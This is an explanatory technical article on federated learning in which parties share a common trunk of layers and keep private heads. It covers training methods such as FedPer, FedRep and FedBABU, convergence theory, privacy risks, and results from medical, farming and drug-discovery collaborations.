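# Common Trunk, Private Heads: Neural Networks Trained by Several Parties and What Their Shared Weights Reveal

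## What is a common trunk with private heads, and who uses one?

A common trunk with private heads is a way for several organisations or devices to train neural networks together without pooling their data. Each participant, or party, holds a complete network. The lower layers form the trunk, which all parties train jointly and whose weights are identical at every party. The upper layers form the head, which each party trains on its own records and keeps to itself. This is a form of personalised federated learning. Federated learning trains a model on data that stay with their owners, and the personalised kind gives each party its own model. Researchers have tried the arrangement on data from hospitals, farms and mobile devices, and ten pharmaceutical companies have used it on their confidential records.

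Parties need a common trunk with private heads when they hold the same kind of input but have labelled it differently. Suppose radiologists at one hospital have marked whether the heart is enlarged on its chest X-rays, while radiologists at another have marked lung congestion on theirs. Patients with an enlarged heart are more prone to congestion, so each collection should help with the other hospital's task. Ordinary federated learning cannot combine the two, because it trains a single model with a single set of outputs. Tayebi Arasteh, Isfort and colleagues (2023) start from this example in *Collaborative training of medical artificial intelligence models with non-uniform labels*. They give the hospitals shared layers that extract features from the image, and give each site its own classifier.

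The researchers tested the design on more than 695,000 chest X-rays from five institutions. In one experiment, a party with only 2,000 images trained alongside a party with 122,294 images and different labels. The smaller party's score rose from 0.86 to 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking of sick above healthy patients. When the same party had 15,000 images of its own, its score rose only from 0.94 to 0.95. When all five institutions' datasets were used, three parties improved by small but statistically significant amounts and two stayed level. So the design mainly helped the party that was short of data. The researchers simulated the collaboration inside one institution's network, with the datasets on separate machines.

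### Layers, gradients and rounds

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The output of the last layer is the prediction. A loss function measures how far the prediction is from the correct label, and training changes the weights so that the average loss falls. The gradient contains one number per weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient. Computing the gradient on all the records at every step would be slow, so most training uses a small sample of them, called a batch.

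In federated learning, a coordinator, usually a central server, organises training in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual sequence. The coordinator selects the parties for the round and sends them the current weights. Each party computes an update on its own data and returns it. The coordinator then combines the updates, typically by averaging them, and applies the result to the shared model. An update can be the gradient from one batch or the total change in the weights after many local steps. With private heads, each party sends only its update for the trunk.

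### The joint objective

Let there be $P$ parties, and let party $p$ hold $n_p$ records, each an input $x$ with a label $y$. The trunk, with weights $\theta$, turns $x$ into a list of intermediate values $h$. The head of party $p$, with weights $\varphi_p$, turns $h$ into a prediction. In the simplest case the trunk is one layer, $h = \sigma(Wx)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and the head is another, $\hat{y} = V_p h$, where $V_p$ has one row for each task that party $p$ wants to predict. Write $L_p(\theta, \varphi_p)$ for the average loss of party $p$ on its own records. The parties together then solve

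$$\min_{\theta,\,\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_P} \; \sum_{p=1}^{P} w_p \, L_p(\theta, \varphi_p).$$

All parties share one $\theta$, and each party $p$ has its own $\varphi_p$. *Similarity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments* (2026) has a more general version of this sum, in which each party has its own full parameter set. Nothing in the general version connects the parties, so each could minimise its term alone. In the trunk-and-heads version, the shared $\theta$ connects them. In their account of the ten-company project, *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) make the same point by requiring the parties' parameter sets to overlap.

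The numbers $w_p$ set how much each party counts. Arivazhagan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Personalization Layers*, use equal weights, so a device with few records matters as much as one with many. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Federated Learning for Livestock Growth Prediction*, weight each farm by its share of all the records, so every record counts equally and large farms have more influence on the shared layers. The drug companies' default also counted every data point equally.

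The objective also shows why the heads can stay at home. The gradient with respect to $\varphi_p$ involves only $L_p$, so party $p$ can compute it without help and apply it without telling anyone. The gradient with respect to the trunk is the sum

$$\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_p \, \nabla_\theta L_p(\theta, \varphi_p),$$

and each party can compute its own term by passing its prediction error back through its own head. The coordinator has only to add the terms up. It needs no knowledge of the heads, which may differ in depth, width and number of outputs, as long as each accepts the same list $h$.

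Split learning also cuts a network at some layer. As Avent and colleagues describe it, a party runs only the lower layers on its records and sends the output to a server, which finishes the computation. With a common trunk and private heads, each party instead runs the whole network itself and sends changes to weights.

The trunk can be very large. *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (Pejo, Remeli and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical case in which the input is a chemical compound, written as a list of 32,000 zeros and ones that encode which substructures the molecule contains. The trunk is a single layer of 6,000 units, each with one weight per input position, which makes 32,000 × 6,000 = 192 million shared weights. Every party sends and receives that many values in every round, or 768 megabytes in each direction at four bytes per value. A head with 1,000 tasks, attached directly to the 6,000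 units, would add only 6 million weights, so nearly all of the weights in such a model are shared.

### From multi-task learning to personalisation layers

The idea of sharing lower layers is older than federated learning. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) compared networks that each learned one task with a single network that learned several, using one hidden layer for all the tasks and a separate output for each. In one test, the shared network used simulated images of a road to predict the steering direction and eight related quantities, such as the number of lanes and the position of the road's centre. Its steering error was 15.9% lower than that of the best single-task network and 27.7% lower than the single-task average, although both kinds of network were given the same images. Sharing made no difference to the error in predicting the brightness of the centre line.

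In earlier work, Caruana had identified five mechanisms behind such gains, all of which arise because the tasks' error gradients are summed at the shared hidden layer. The trunk gradient above is the same kind of sum. Caruana computed it inside one network with all the data available. Federated learning, a term McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2016, made it possible to compute the sum across parties that never show each other their records.

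Others had already applied multi-task learning in the federated setting, but with mathematical restrictions that do not extend easily to neural networks. Arivazhagan and colleagues removed that limit in 2019 with their method, FedPer. They cite multi-task learning as their main inspiration and treat the upper layers, which they call personalisation layers, as the task-specific part. Their motivating example is that two people can give the same photograph different scores. A shared model cannot tell whose score to predict, so it cannot be right for both. Yet neither person has rated enough photographs to train a network alone; in the dataset they used, 210 people had rated about 160 photographs each. Avent and colleagues argue more generally that some form of personalisation may be essential when the same input has different labels at different parties.

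### Organisations and devices

Federated learning has two typical settings, and private heads fit the first more easily. In the first, which Avent and colleagues call cross-silo, 2 to 100 organisations take part, and they are almost always available and known to the coordinator by name. In the second, cross-device, there can be as many as ten billion phones or sensors. The coordinator calls on perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them in a round, 5% or more of those drop out before the round ends, and a given device will probably take part only once.

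Each party has to store its head and improve it from round to round. Companies with their own servers can do this easily, and in the drug-discovery setting fewer than a dozen of them join every round. A phone that joins only once trains its head against a trunk that later rounds change, so it would have to retrain the head once the trunk was final. Arivazhagan and colleagues assume that all devices stay active throughout, though they regard this as a simplification that an implementation can relax.

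Recent research applies the method in both settings. Wang and colleagues predict livestock growth with layers that all farms share and a prediction head that each farm trains on its own weighing records, which farmers are often reluctant to hand over. *Unlocking Multi-Site Clinical Data* (2026) reports a test of FedPer for analysing autistic children's behaviour at several clinical sites, whose cameras, therapies and patients all differ. *Lightweight Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Computing with Statistical and Device Heterogeneity* (2025) proposes the same division for mobile devices, with shared shallow layers and deep layers that stay on each device. The drug companies' project remains the clearest case of competitors using the arrangement on data they treat as trade secrets.

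### What leaves a party, and who can look at it

| Item | Stays or leaves | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Stays | The party computes on them locally |
| Labels | Stays | They enter the loss, which the party also computes locally |
| Number and meaning of the tasks | Stays | In the drug project, only a company's own files link an output column to a laboratory test |
| Weights and architecture of the head | Stays | Parties may choose different designs |
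| Trunk update | Leaves | One value per trunk weight in the basic scheme, every round |
| Size of the trunk | Leaves | The length of the message gives it away, even under encryption |
| Timing of messages | Leaves | Anyone who monitors the traffic can record it |

In some versions, devices send slightly more. In FedPer, for example, each device also sends its number of training records, which the coordinator uses to weight the average.

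The table covers what a party transmits directly. It is harder to determine what an observer can infer from it, because the error that shaped the trunk update came from the labels and passed back through the private head. *Privacy @ MELLODDY*, by the drug project's privacy team, Pejó, Remeli and Ács, points out that gradients closer to the output contain more information about a compound's measured activity, and those gradients stay private. The team concludes that sharing only the first layers reduces the risk "to some extent", so what the shared layers reveal still needs to be examined.

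Three observers matter most. The coordinator receives every party's trunk update in every round, and can see each update separately unless some protection hides it. A fellow party receives the combined trunk in every round it joins and knows its own contribution; in the drug project, this observer is also a business competitor. A later buyer sees only the finished trunk. Oldenhof and colleagues raise the possibility of a sale when they discuss how partners might divide the proceeds from a jointly trained model. Researchers usually start by assuming that the coordinator and the parties are honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but infer whatever they can from the messages they receive.

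Such an observer can attack in two main ways. One is gradient inversion, which reconstructs training inputs from the gradient they produced. The attacker guesses a record, computes the gradient it would give, and adjusts the guess until the two gradients match. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) credits the method to Zhu and colleagues and describes its core objective as essentially unchanged since. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists extensions to large batches, leakage over several rounds, and text.

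Membership inference only tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The answer can itself be sensitive, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes for a medical study of patients with a rare disease. Among drug companies, it could expose which compounds a rival is working on. To harm the rival, though, the attacker must also link the record to the party that holds it, a step called attribution.

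Secure aggregation, one of two standard defences, is a cryptographic protocol that lets the coordinator learn the sum of the parties' updates but no single update. This makes it harder to attribute information to a particular party, but the sum can still contain traces of individual records.

Differential privacy adds random noise to a computation so that its result barely depends on any one record or, in a stronger version, on any one party's whole data. Formally, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in that contribution, and any set $S$ of possible results, a randomised algorithm $A$ must satisfy

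$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta,$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) and $\delta$ mean stronger protection and, as a rule, more noise.

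## How are the trunk and the heads trained together?

All methods for training the trunk and heads together use the rounds described earlier. They differ in how much work a party does between messages and in when it adjusts its head.

### Summing gradients after every batch

The most direct method uses the trunk gradient of the joint objective as it stands. At step $t$ every party holds the same trunk $\theta^t$ and its own head $\varphi_p^t$. It computes the gradients for both on one batch and applies the head gradient itself,

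$$\varphi_p^{t+1} = \varphi_p^t - \eta \, \nabla_{\varphi} L_p(\theta^t, \varphi_p^t),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. It sends the trunk gradient $g_p = \nabla_\theta L_p(\theta^t, \varphi_p^t)$ to the coordinator, which returns the new trunk

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta \sum_{p} w_p \, g_p .$$

In a small worked example, the trunk has two weights and one output, $h = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, and each head multiplies $h$ by a single number. Parties A and B each hold two records, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). A's labels are 2 and 4, and B's are −1 and −2. Each party's second label is twice its first, so the trunk (1, 2) fits both, with a head of 2 for A and −1 for B. The loss on a record is half the squared error, the two parties' losses are weighted equally, and $\eta$ is 0.2. Training starts from the trunk (1, 1), with heads of 1 for A and −1 for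 B.

A predicts 1 for both records, so its errors (prediction minus label) are −1 and −3. Its trunk gradient is the average of head × error × input, which is ½ · 1 · (−1, −3) = (−0.5, −1.5). Its head gradient is the average of error × $h$, which is −2, so its head rises to 1.4. B predicts −1 for both records, so its errors are 0 and 1. Its trunk gradient is ½ · (−1) · (0, 1) = (0, −0.5), and its head moves to −1.1. The coordinator averages the two trunk gradients to get (−0.25, −1) and moves the trunk to (1.05, 1.2). A's loss falls from 2.5 to 1.42 and B's from 0.25 to 0.12. Both parties' gradients raise the second trunk weight even though their labels have opposite signs, because B's negative head reverses the sign of its error.

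The drawback is the number of messages. With the 192-million-weight trunk described earlier, a thousand batches would mean sending 768 gigabytes in each direction. A party can make each message more useful by training its head first. In *Personalized Federated Learning with Exact Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022), Nikoloutsopoulos, Koutsopoulos and Titsias have each party take several steps on the head alone, then compute one gradient for the whole network and send the trunk part. In *Partially Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), Mishchenko, Gorbunov and colleagues have each party fit the head almost completely before each trunk gradient.

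### Several local steps: FedPer and FedRep

In FedPer, a party trains for longer before it reports. It starts from the current trunk and its stored head, and updates both together for several epochs, or passes through its data. It then sends its trunk weights $\theta_p$, and the coordinator averages them in proportion to the parties' numbers of records:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_p \frac{n_p}{\sum_q n_q} \, \theta_p .$$

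Arivazhagan and colleagues ran four epochs between averages, for 100 rounds. If each party takes only one step on all its data, averaging weights gives the same trunk as averaging gradients with the same party weights. In the example, A would arrive at (1.1, 1.3) and B at (1, 1.1), which again average to (1.05, 1.2). Taking more steps between averages reduces the number of messages but lets the trunks drift apart. After a second local step, they are at about (1.16, 1.61) and (0.99, 1.19), and each party is computing its gradients on a trunk that the other does not have.

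Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, separate the two kinds of update. Their method, FedRep, has each selected party do the following:

1. Receive the trunk and hold it fixed.
2. Take many steps on the head, starting from the head it stored last time.
3. Hold the new head fixed and take a smaller number of steps on the trunk.
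4. Send the trunk weights, which the coordinator averages with equal weight for each party.

In most of their experiments, a party trained its head for ten epochs and then the trunk for one or five. Extra head steps cannot make the trunks drift, because the trunk's weights stay fixed during those steps. *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* (Pillutla, Malik and colleagues, 2022) proves convergence for both alternating and simultaneous updates.

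### Frozen and disposable heads

*FedBABU* (Oh, Kim and Yun, 2021) leaves the heads out of joint training. The coordinator draws one random head and gives every party the same copy. The parties update only the trunk, and each fits its own head after joint training ends. Until then the head is not secret, because the coordinator chose it.

When Oh and colleagues trained a single network on pooled data, freezing a random head barely reduced accuracy, but freezing a random trunk and training only the head worked badly. Jang and Choi (2024), in *Personalized Federated Learning via Sequential Layer Expansion in Representation Learning*, keep the head frozen and unfreeze the trunk one layer at a time, so that parties send only part of the trunk in the early rounds.

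*Federated Reconstruction* (Singhal, Sidahmed and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method designed for phones that may take part only once. In each round, a selected device splits its records into a support set and a query set. It fits a new head to the support set with the trunk fixed, then updates the trunk on the query set with the head fixed. It sends the change in the trunk and deletes the head. Because the trunk is updated on records that the head was not fitted to, training favours trunks on which a new head quickly generalises. Singhal and colleagues show that, with one trunk step per round, the method is a simplified form of meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks.

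The table shows the results of one round of each method on the example, with the same starting trunk and learning rate. The ideal ratio of the second trunk weight to the first is 2. Only the ratio matters, since a head can make up for the trunk's overall scale.

| Method | Heads used (A, B) | A's trunk gradient | B's trunk gradient | New trunk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient summing, or FedPer with one local step | 1, −1 | (−0.5, −1.5) | (0, −0.5) | (1.05, 1.20) | 1.14 |
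| FedRep, heads fitted exactly | 3, −1.5 | (1.5, −1.5) | (0.375, −0.375) | (0.81, 1.19) | 1.46 |
| FedBABU, both heads frozen at 1 | 1, 1 | (−0.5, −1.5) | (1, 1.5) | (0.95, 1.00) | 1.05 |
| Reconstruction, head fitted to the first record and trunk updated on the second | 2, −1 | (0, −4) | (0, −1) | (1.00, 1.50) | 1.50 |

This toy problem shows how the methods work, though one round is not enough to rank them. In FedRep, the fitted heads have already corrected the scale of the predictions, so the only remaining error is in the ratio. In FedBABU, the two parties' gradients for the second weight cancel exactly because A and B share a frozen head but their labels run in opposite directions. Sharing a frozen head makes sense only if a given label means the same thing for every party. FedBABU therefore suits parties that hold different mixtures of the same classes, as in the paper's experiments,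 but not hospitals that have labelled different diseases.

### What can be proved in the linear case

Collins and colleagues analyse FedRep when both trunk and heads are linear. The trunk is a matrix $B$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, so $h = B^\top x$ reduces $d$ input values to $k$, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. Each head is a list of $k$ numbers. The analysis assumes that the labels of party $p$ follow exactly

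$$y = (\varphi_p^*)^\top (B^*)^\top x ,$$

where asterisks mark the true values. The best model for party $p$ is then the $d$-number vector $B^*\varphi_p^*$, a shared matrix times a private vector.

A party working alone has to find all $d$ numbers. Each record gives it one equation, so it needs about $d$ records. If it already has $B^*$, it can compute $h$ for every record and only has to find the $k$ numbers of its head. Without noise, $k$ suitable records are enough. The matrix $B^*$ has $dk$ entries, but the records of all the parties help determine them.

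A single shared model cannot make this saving, because its best solution is the average of the parties' vectors. In the example, the true heads of 2 and −1 average to 0.5, so the shared model would predict 0.5 and 1 for both parties and be wrong for each. It would also reveal only one direction of the trunk, however large $k$ was.

In the version of FedRep that the proof covers, each selected party draws $m$ new records every round, solves for its best head exactly and takes one gradient step on the trunk. The coordinator averages the resulting trunks and makes the columns of the average orthonormal (of unit length and at right angles to each other). Training can recover only the $k$-dimensional space that the columns of $B^*$ span, not $B^*$ itself, because heads can undo any invertible mixing of the trunk's $k$ outputs. The proof therefore measures error by $\mathrm{dist}(B, B^*)$, the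 sine of the largest angle between the column spaces of $B$ and $B^*$, which is 0 when the spaces coincide.

The theorem rests on three stated assumptions:

- Inputs at every party have mean zero, equal variance in all directions, no correlations and few extreme values.
- The true heads of any group of parties that might be selected together span all $k$ directions.
- The true heads all have length $\sqrt{k}$, and $B^*$ has orthonormal columns.

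Let $rP$ parties take part in each round. Stack the true heads of any such group in a matrix, divide it by $\sqrt{rP}$, and let $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest singular values that any group can give. They measure how evenly the heads cover the $k$ directions. Write $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ and $E_0 = 1 - \mathrm{dist}^2(B^0, B^*)$, where $B^0$ is the starting trunk. If $\eta \le 1/(4\sigma_{\max}^2)$ and, for some constant $c$,

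$$m \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\kappa^4}{E_0^2}\left(\frac{k^2 d}{rP} + k^3 \log(rP)\right),$$

then with high probability, after $T$ rounds,

$$\mathrm{dist}(B^T, B^*) \;\le\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta E_0 \sigma_{\min}^2\right)^{T/2} \mathrm{dist}(B^0, B^*).$$

The bound on the error thus shrinks by a constant factor every round. For fixed $k$, $\kappa$ and $r$, the number of records each party needs grows as $d/P + \log P$, whereas a party training alone would need about $d$. With $d = 10{,}000$ input values and $P = 100$ parties, each party needs roughly 105 records instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

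The term $k^3 \log(rP)$, however, does not shrink when more parties join. For the drug companies' typical trunk, with $d$ = 32,000 and $k$ = 6,000, $k^3$ is over 200 billion, so the theorem guarantees no saving. There may still be a saving in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number of records and fewer may be enough.

The proof also needs a reasonable starting trunk, so each party sends the coordinator the average of $y^2 x x^\top$ over its first batch. Collins and colleagues state that this does not compromise privacy, but that is doubtful for small batches. If a batch held one record with a non-zero label, the coordinator could recover the input up to a scale factor. In their simulations, FedRep converged equally well from a random start, so parties may not need this step.

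Deep networks break most of the assumptions. Their trunks are not linear, and Collins and colleagues leave that case to future work. Real labels contain noise, and parties reuse the same records across rounds. Inputs also differ between parties. Mishchenko and colleagues give the examples of hospital scanners with different contrast and phones with different cameras, and suggest keeping the first layers private and sharing the last ones in such cases. The condition on the heads fails when there are too few tasks. For example, two hospitals with one label each can determine at most two directions of a linear trunk.

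Mishchenko and colleagues prove a different guarantee, which does not require linearity. They assume that some trunk $\theta^*$ lets every party reach its own lowest possible loss with a suitable head. They also assume that the trunk gradients parties compute with fully fitted heads satisfy a condition similar to convexity. Gradient descent on the trunk then converges as fast as it would on one pooled dataset, however much the parties' data differ, and it still converges when some parties' updates arrive late.

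Their first assumption holds trivially if the head contains the whole network, because every party can then reach its optimum, but the parties no longer share anything. *An Optimal Algorithm for Strongly Convex Min-min Optimization* (2022) covers a still narrower class of problems, in which the loss has a single, well-curved minimum. It gives a bound on the rounds needed for federated reconstruction that depends on the curvature in the shared weights. Neural networks do not generally satisfy either set of conditions, so the case for these methods rests on experiments.

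### How the methods have performed

Collins and colleagues compared FedRep with FedPer in seven settings, using small photographs, handwriting and tweets. FedRep was more accurate in all seven, by 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points. When 100 parties each held 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, FedRep reached 56.1% accuracy, FedPer 55.7%, and parties training alone 41.3%. FedRep's parties also trained their heads for ten additional epochs per round, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of alternating the updates.

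The methods ranked differently when others ran them. Oh and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-100 with a different network and 100 parties, ten of which took part in each round. When each party held at most ten classes and trained for one epoch between averages, FedBABU reached 76.0% accuracy, FedPer 69.4% and FedRep 60.1%. Parties training alone reached 61.5%, slightly more than with FedRep. Oh and colleagues attribute FedRep's poor result to too little training of the trunk.

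Details of the network also affect training. Flower's *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, a reimplementation of FedRep in an open-source library for federated learning, adds batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. According to its documentation, without these layers "training will definitely collapse". Published differences of one or two points between FedPer and FedRep are therefore weak grounds for choosing one over the other. *Exploring Personalized Federated Learning Architectures for Violence Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2025) gives a more practical reason for choosing FedPer, namely that Flower's developers were actively maintaining the code.

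In a 2026 test of private heads, Wang and colleagues predicted the weights of 25,422 cattle on 110 Australian farms, updating the trunk and heads together as in FedPer. A single model shared by all the farms had a typical error (root mean square) of 42.8 kg. Private heads cut it to 23.4 kg, closing much of the gap to a model trained on the pooled data, which reached 14.3 kg. The size of the gain may not carry over to real weighings, because the farms had weighed each animal only 2.5 times on average and most of the monthly weights were estimates.

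### How a newcomer joins

A party that arrives after joint training needs only the finished trunk and some labelled records. It runs its records through the trunk once, stores the resulting lists $h$, and trains a head with them as its inputs. It sends nothing to the coordinator, and the trunk does not change.

Collins and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 20 input values per record and a two-output trunk trained with 100 parties. A newcomer given the trunk could fit an accurate model from as few as two records, as the theory predicts, but needed on the order of 20 without it. They then trained a trunk on handwritten letters and gave it to 100 newcomers, who each held 500 images of handwritten digits. Heads on the FedRep trunk were clearly more accurate than heads on trunks trained by other methods.

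Fitting the head can be very quick. In a harder FedBABU setting, with ten local epochs between averages, accuracy was 18.5% with the random head. Fitting the whole network for one epoch, or ten updates, raised it to 63.3%, and five epochs raised it to 66.3%. With one local epoch between averages, fitting the head alone gave 75.97%, against 76.02% for the whole network, so a newcomer gains almost nothing by changing the trunk.

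Singhal and colleagues tested how well federated reconstruction predicts film ratings for newcomers. Their model multiplies a private vector for each user by a shared table of films. The vector is not an output layer, but a newcomer fits it in the same way. For users who had taken no part in training, federated reconstruction had an error of 0.907 rating points. When they trained the table centrally in the ordinary way and then fitted vectors for new users, the error was 1.36. A shared part that works well for the parties who trained it may therefore work poorly for newcomers unless training has prepared it for them. Predictions for newcomers with no ratings were useless.

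### What goes wrong in training

A party that misses many rounds returns with a stale head, one fitted to an old trunk. Even if the trunk has improved since then, the head may not match it, because equally good trunks can arrange their outputs differently. In the worked example, the trunk (1, 2) with a head of 2 and the trunk (−1, −2) with a head of −2 give identical predictions. A party that used its old head of 2 with the second trunk would get every sign wrong. Because of this mismatch, the party's loss jumps when it receives the new trunk. If it then updates trunk and head together, its first trunk gradients mostly reflect the mismatch.

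Refitting the head before updating the trunk addresses the problem of old heads. Arivazhagan and colleagues tried one epoch of refitting at the start of each FedPer round. Accuracy improved on CIFAR-100 but did not noticeably change on their photo ratings, though all their parties took part in every round, so no head was ever very old. FedRep normally refits the head first. Reconstruction avoids old heads entirely, which matters most with phones. Singhal and colleagues describe a keyboard app deployed on hundreds of millions of devices, more than 99% of which would have had no trained private part without reconstruction.

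Direct evidence that staleness harms accuracy is limited. In the film-rating test, a method equivalent to FedPer, with stored user vectors, had an error of 0.939, compared with 0.907 for reconstruction. Singhal and colleagues suggest staleness as a possible cause, but they measured the two figures on different groups of users. Reconstruction did work at scale in the keyboard app, where clicks on recommended stickers and GIFs rose by 29.3%. To make it work, the developers excluded devices with too few examples and selected more devices than they needed, since some dropped out before reporting.

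**Large parties can dominate the trunk.** When the coordinator weights parties by number of records, a few large ones can determine almost the whole update. The average loss then looks good while small parties' errors stay high, so the coordinator needs separate results for each party to notice the problem. FedPer can have this problem because its averaging step weights devices by number of records, even though its objective counts them equally. FedRep avoids it by weighting parties equally, but this gives a party with few, noisy records as much influence as any other.

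Wang and colleagues tried a compromise, weighting each farm by the square root of its number of records. A farm with 100 times as many records then has only ten times the influence. This reduced the error of the single shared model from 42.8 to 39.6 kg, but with private heads the error rose from 23.4 to 26.8 kg. The heads may already have corrected most of the bias towards large farms. These errors are also averaged over all animals, so large farms dominate them, which could hide an improvement on small farms.

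Parties whose tasks need different features push the trunk's weights in different directions. Suppose B's labels in the example were 2 and −1 instead of −1 and −2. A would still need the trunk (1, 2), while B would need (2, −1), which is at right angles to it. With only one trunk output, fitting A's labels exactly gives the lowest total loss. B's best head is then zero, so B predicts zero for every input. A second trunk output would let both parties fit their labels. In a real network, such a conflict shows up as large trunk gradients from individual parties that nearly cancel when summed, and as parties doing worse than they would alone.

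Long local training makes the conflict worse, because the trunks drift further before the coordinator averages them. When Oh and colleagues raised the number of local epochs per round from one to ten and kept the total amount of training fixed, FedPer's accuracy fell from 69.4% to 59.5%, and FedBABU's fell by about as much. More frequent averaging helps, but it requires more communication.

Some parties may still lose by taking part. When each of 100 parties had to distinguish only two classes of photograph, Collins and colleagues measured 89.8% accuracy for training alone and 87.7% for FedRep. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 25 farms, the joint trunk helped 14 of the 15 farms with up to 500 animals, one of the five with 501 to 1,000, and none of the five larger ones. On the largest, with 3,419 animals, the error was 23.4 kg with the joint trunk and 13.4 kg without it. These comparisons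 do not show whether the cause is conflicting tasks or, more simply, that a party with plenty of data for its task has little to gain. In either case, a party can protect itself by also training a model alone, comparing the two on held-back records, and using the better one.

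## Where should the network be cut?

The best place for the cut depends on how the parties' data differ. Private output layers suit parties with different labels, and private input layers suit parties with different scanners, cameras or microphones. Mishchenko and colleagues leave finding the right split to future work, so parties have to rely on experiments and what they know about their data.

### Labels, sensors and scanners

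Private output layers clearly suit the hospitals that mark different findings on chest X-rays, since their images look much the same. *Think Locally, Act Globally* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces LG-FedAvg, a method that reverses this arrangement. Each party keeps its own input layers, which turn a record into a list of features. The parties share the upper layers, which turn those features into a prediction, and send updates only for these shared layers.

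Liang and colleagues trained a network on 100 devices holding upright handwritten digits, then added a device whose digits were rotated by 90 degrees. An ordinary shared model, retrained on the new device alone, reached 91.8% accuracy on rotated digits but fell to 32.0% on upright ones. With LG-FedAvg, the new device trained its own input layers before adjusting the shared ones, and accuracy was 92.9% on rotated digits and 96.6% on upright ones. The ordinary model recovered to 97.4% on upright digits only when a tenth of the original devices also retrained, which requires more communication.

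A whole private layer can be more than the parties need. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which replace each value $z$ inside the network with

$$\gamma \, \frac{z - \mu}{s} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of that value over a batch, and training sets the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. A scanner with higher contrast changes the mean and spread of the values, so a party can correct for much of the difference here. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *FedBN*, keep the normalisation layers private and average everything else.

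One of their tests used brain scans from four medical institutions with different equipment and protocols to distinguish autistic people from a control group. Only 64 of the network's roughly 96,000 weights (the scales and shifts) were private. Accuracy was higher than with all weights shared at three institutions (65.6% versus 62.7%, 75.1% versus 73.1%, and 65.5% versus 64.7%) but lower at the fourth (68.6% versus 70.7%). These differences are modest, since repeated runs at a single institution varied by up to about three points.

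The effect was larger for photographs of everyday objects from four sources. For the party whose pictures came from a digital SLR camera, accuracy was 66.9% when it shared everything, 78.7% when it trained alone and 83.1% when it kept its normalisation private. Li and colleagues also prove that private normalisation makes the training loss fall faster, but the proof applies only to a very wide two-layer network and gives no guarantee about new records.

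Keeping the input layers private instead of the output layers can remove most of the benefit of joint training. *Federated Ensemble Learning with Progressive Model Personalization* (Emrani, Najafi and Motahari, 2026) tested both arrangements on parties that differed mainly in which classes they held. When each of 100 parties had five of the ten classes in a set of small photographs, accuracy was 74.7% with private output layers (FedPer), 61.1% with private input layers (LG-FedAvg) and 59.4% when parties trained alone. FedPer was ahead in all six of the paper's settings.

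How much to keep private is a separate choice from which end to keep private. Liang and colleagues analyse it for linear models with $d$ inputs and $n$ records per party. Each party's true weights are a common vector plus a private deviation with variance $\rho^2$, and the labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If a party mixes a model trained alone, with weight $\alpha$, and a model shared by everyone, with weight $1-\alpha$, the best mixture is

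$$\alpha^* = \frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2 + d\sigma^2/n}.$$

If $\rho^2$ equals $d\sigma^2/n$, the party should weight the two models equally. With ten times as many records, it should give its own model a weight of 0.91. Liang and colleagues use $\alpha$ to guide what proportion of layers to keep private. Because the formula mixes two complete models instead of cutting one, it shows that more data or larger differences favour a larger private part, but not at which layer to cut.

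### Input layers, output layers or adapters?

Pillutla and colleagues made the most direct comparison of which parts of a network to keep private. They tried private input layers, private output layers and private adapters, and shared the rest of the network. Adapters are small modules inserted throughout a network. Each one passes a layer's output through a narrow middle layer and adds the result back to the original output, so an adapter whose weights are all zero changes nothing.

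They used four datasets in which each party was a real person:

- posts by 1,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, for predicting the next word;
- photographs by 823 Wikipedia contributors, for recognising 2,028 landmarks;
- characters handwritten by 1,114 people;
- recordings of 902 people reading aloud, for transcription.

The networks had between 6 and 15 million weights. For text, the private "input layer" and "output layer" were the first and last transformer layers (a transformer is the type of network behind most language models). Every method started from the same jointly trained model. For comparison, Pillutla and colleagues gave each party a fully private model, either by training the whole network further on the party's own data or by one of two methods that also keep it close to a shared model. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over parties. For the fully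 private models, it shows the best of the three methods.

| Task | One shared model | Fully private model | Private input layer | Private output layer | Private adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 23.82 | 25.21 | 24.44 | 25.05 | 24.82 |
| Landmarks | 51.43 | 62.92 | 53.94 | 56.64 | 66.41 |
| Handwriting | 93.18 | 94.13 | 93.62 | 93.57 | 94.13 |

The speech results are percentages of words transcribed wrongly, so lower is better. Private input layers gave 15.13%, adapters 15.50%, output layers 15.53% and further training of the whole network 15.55%.

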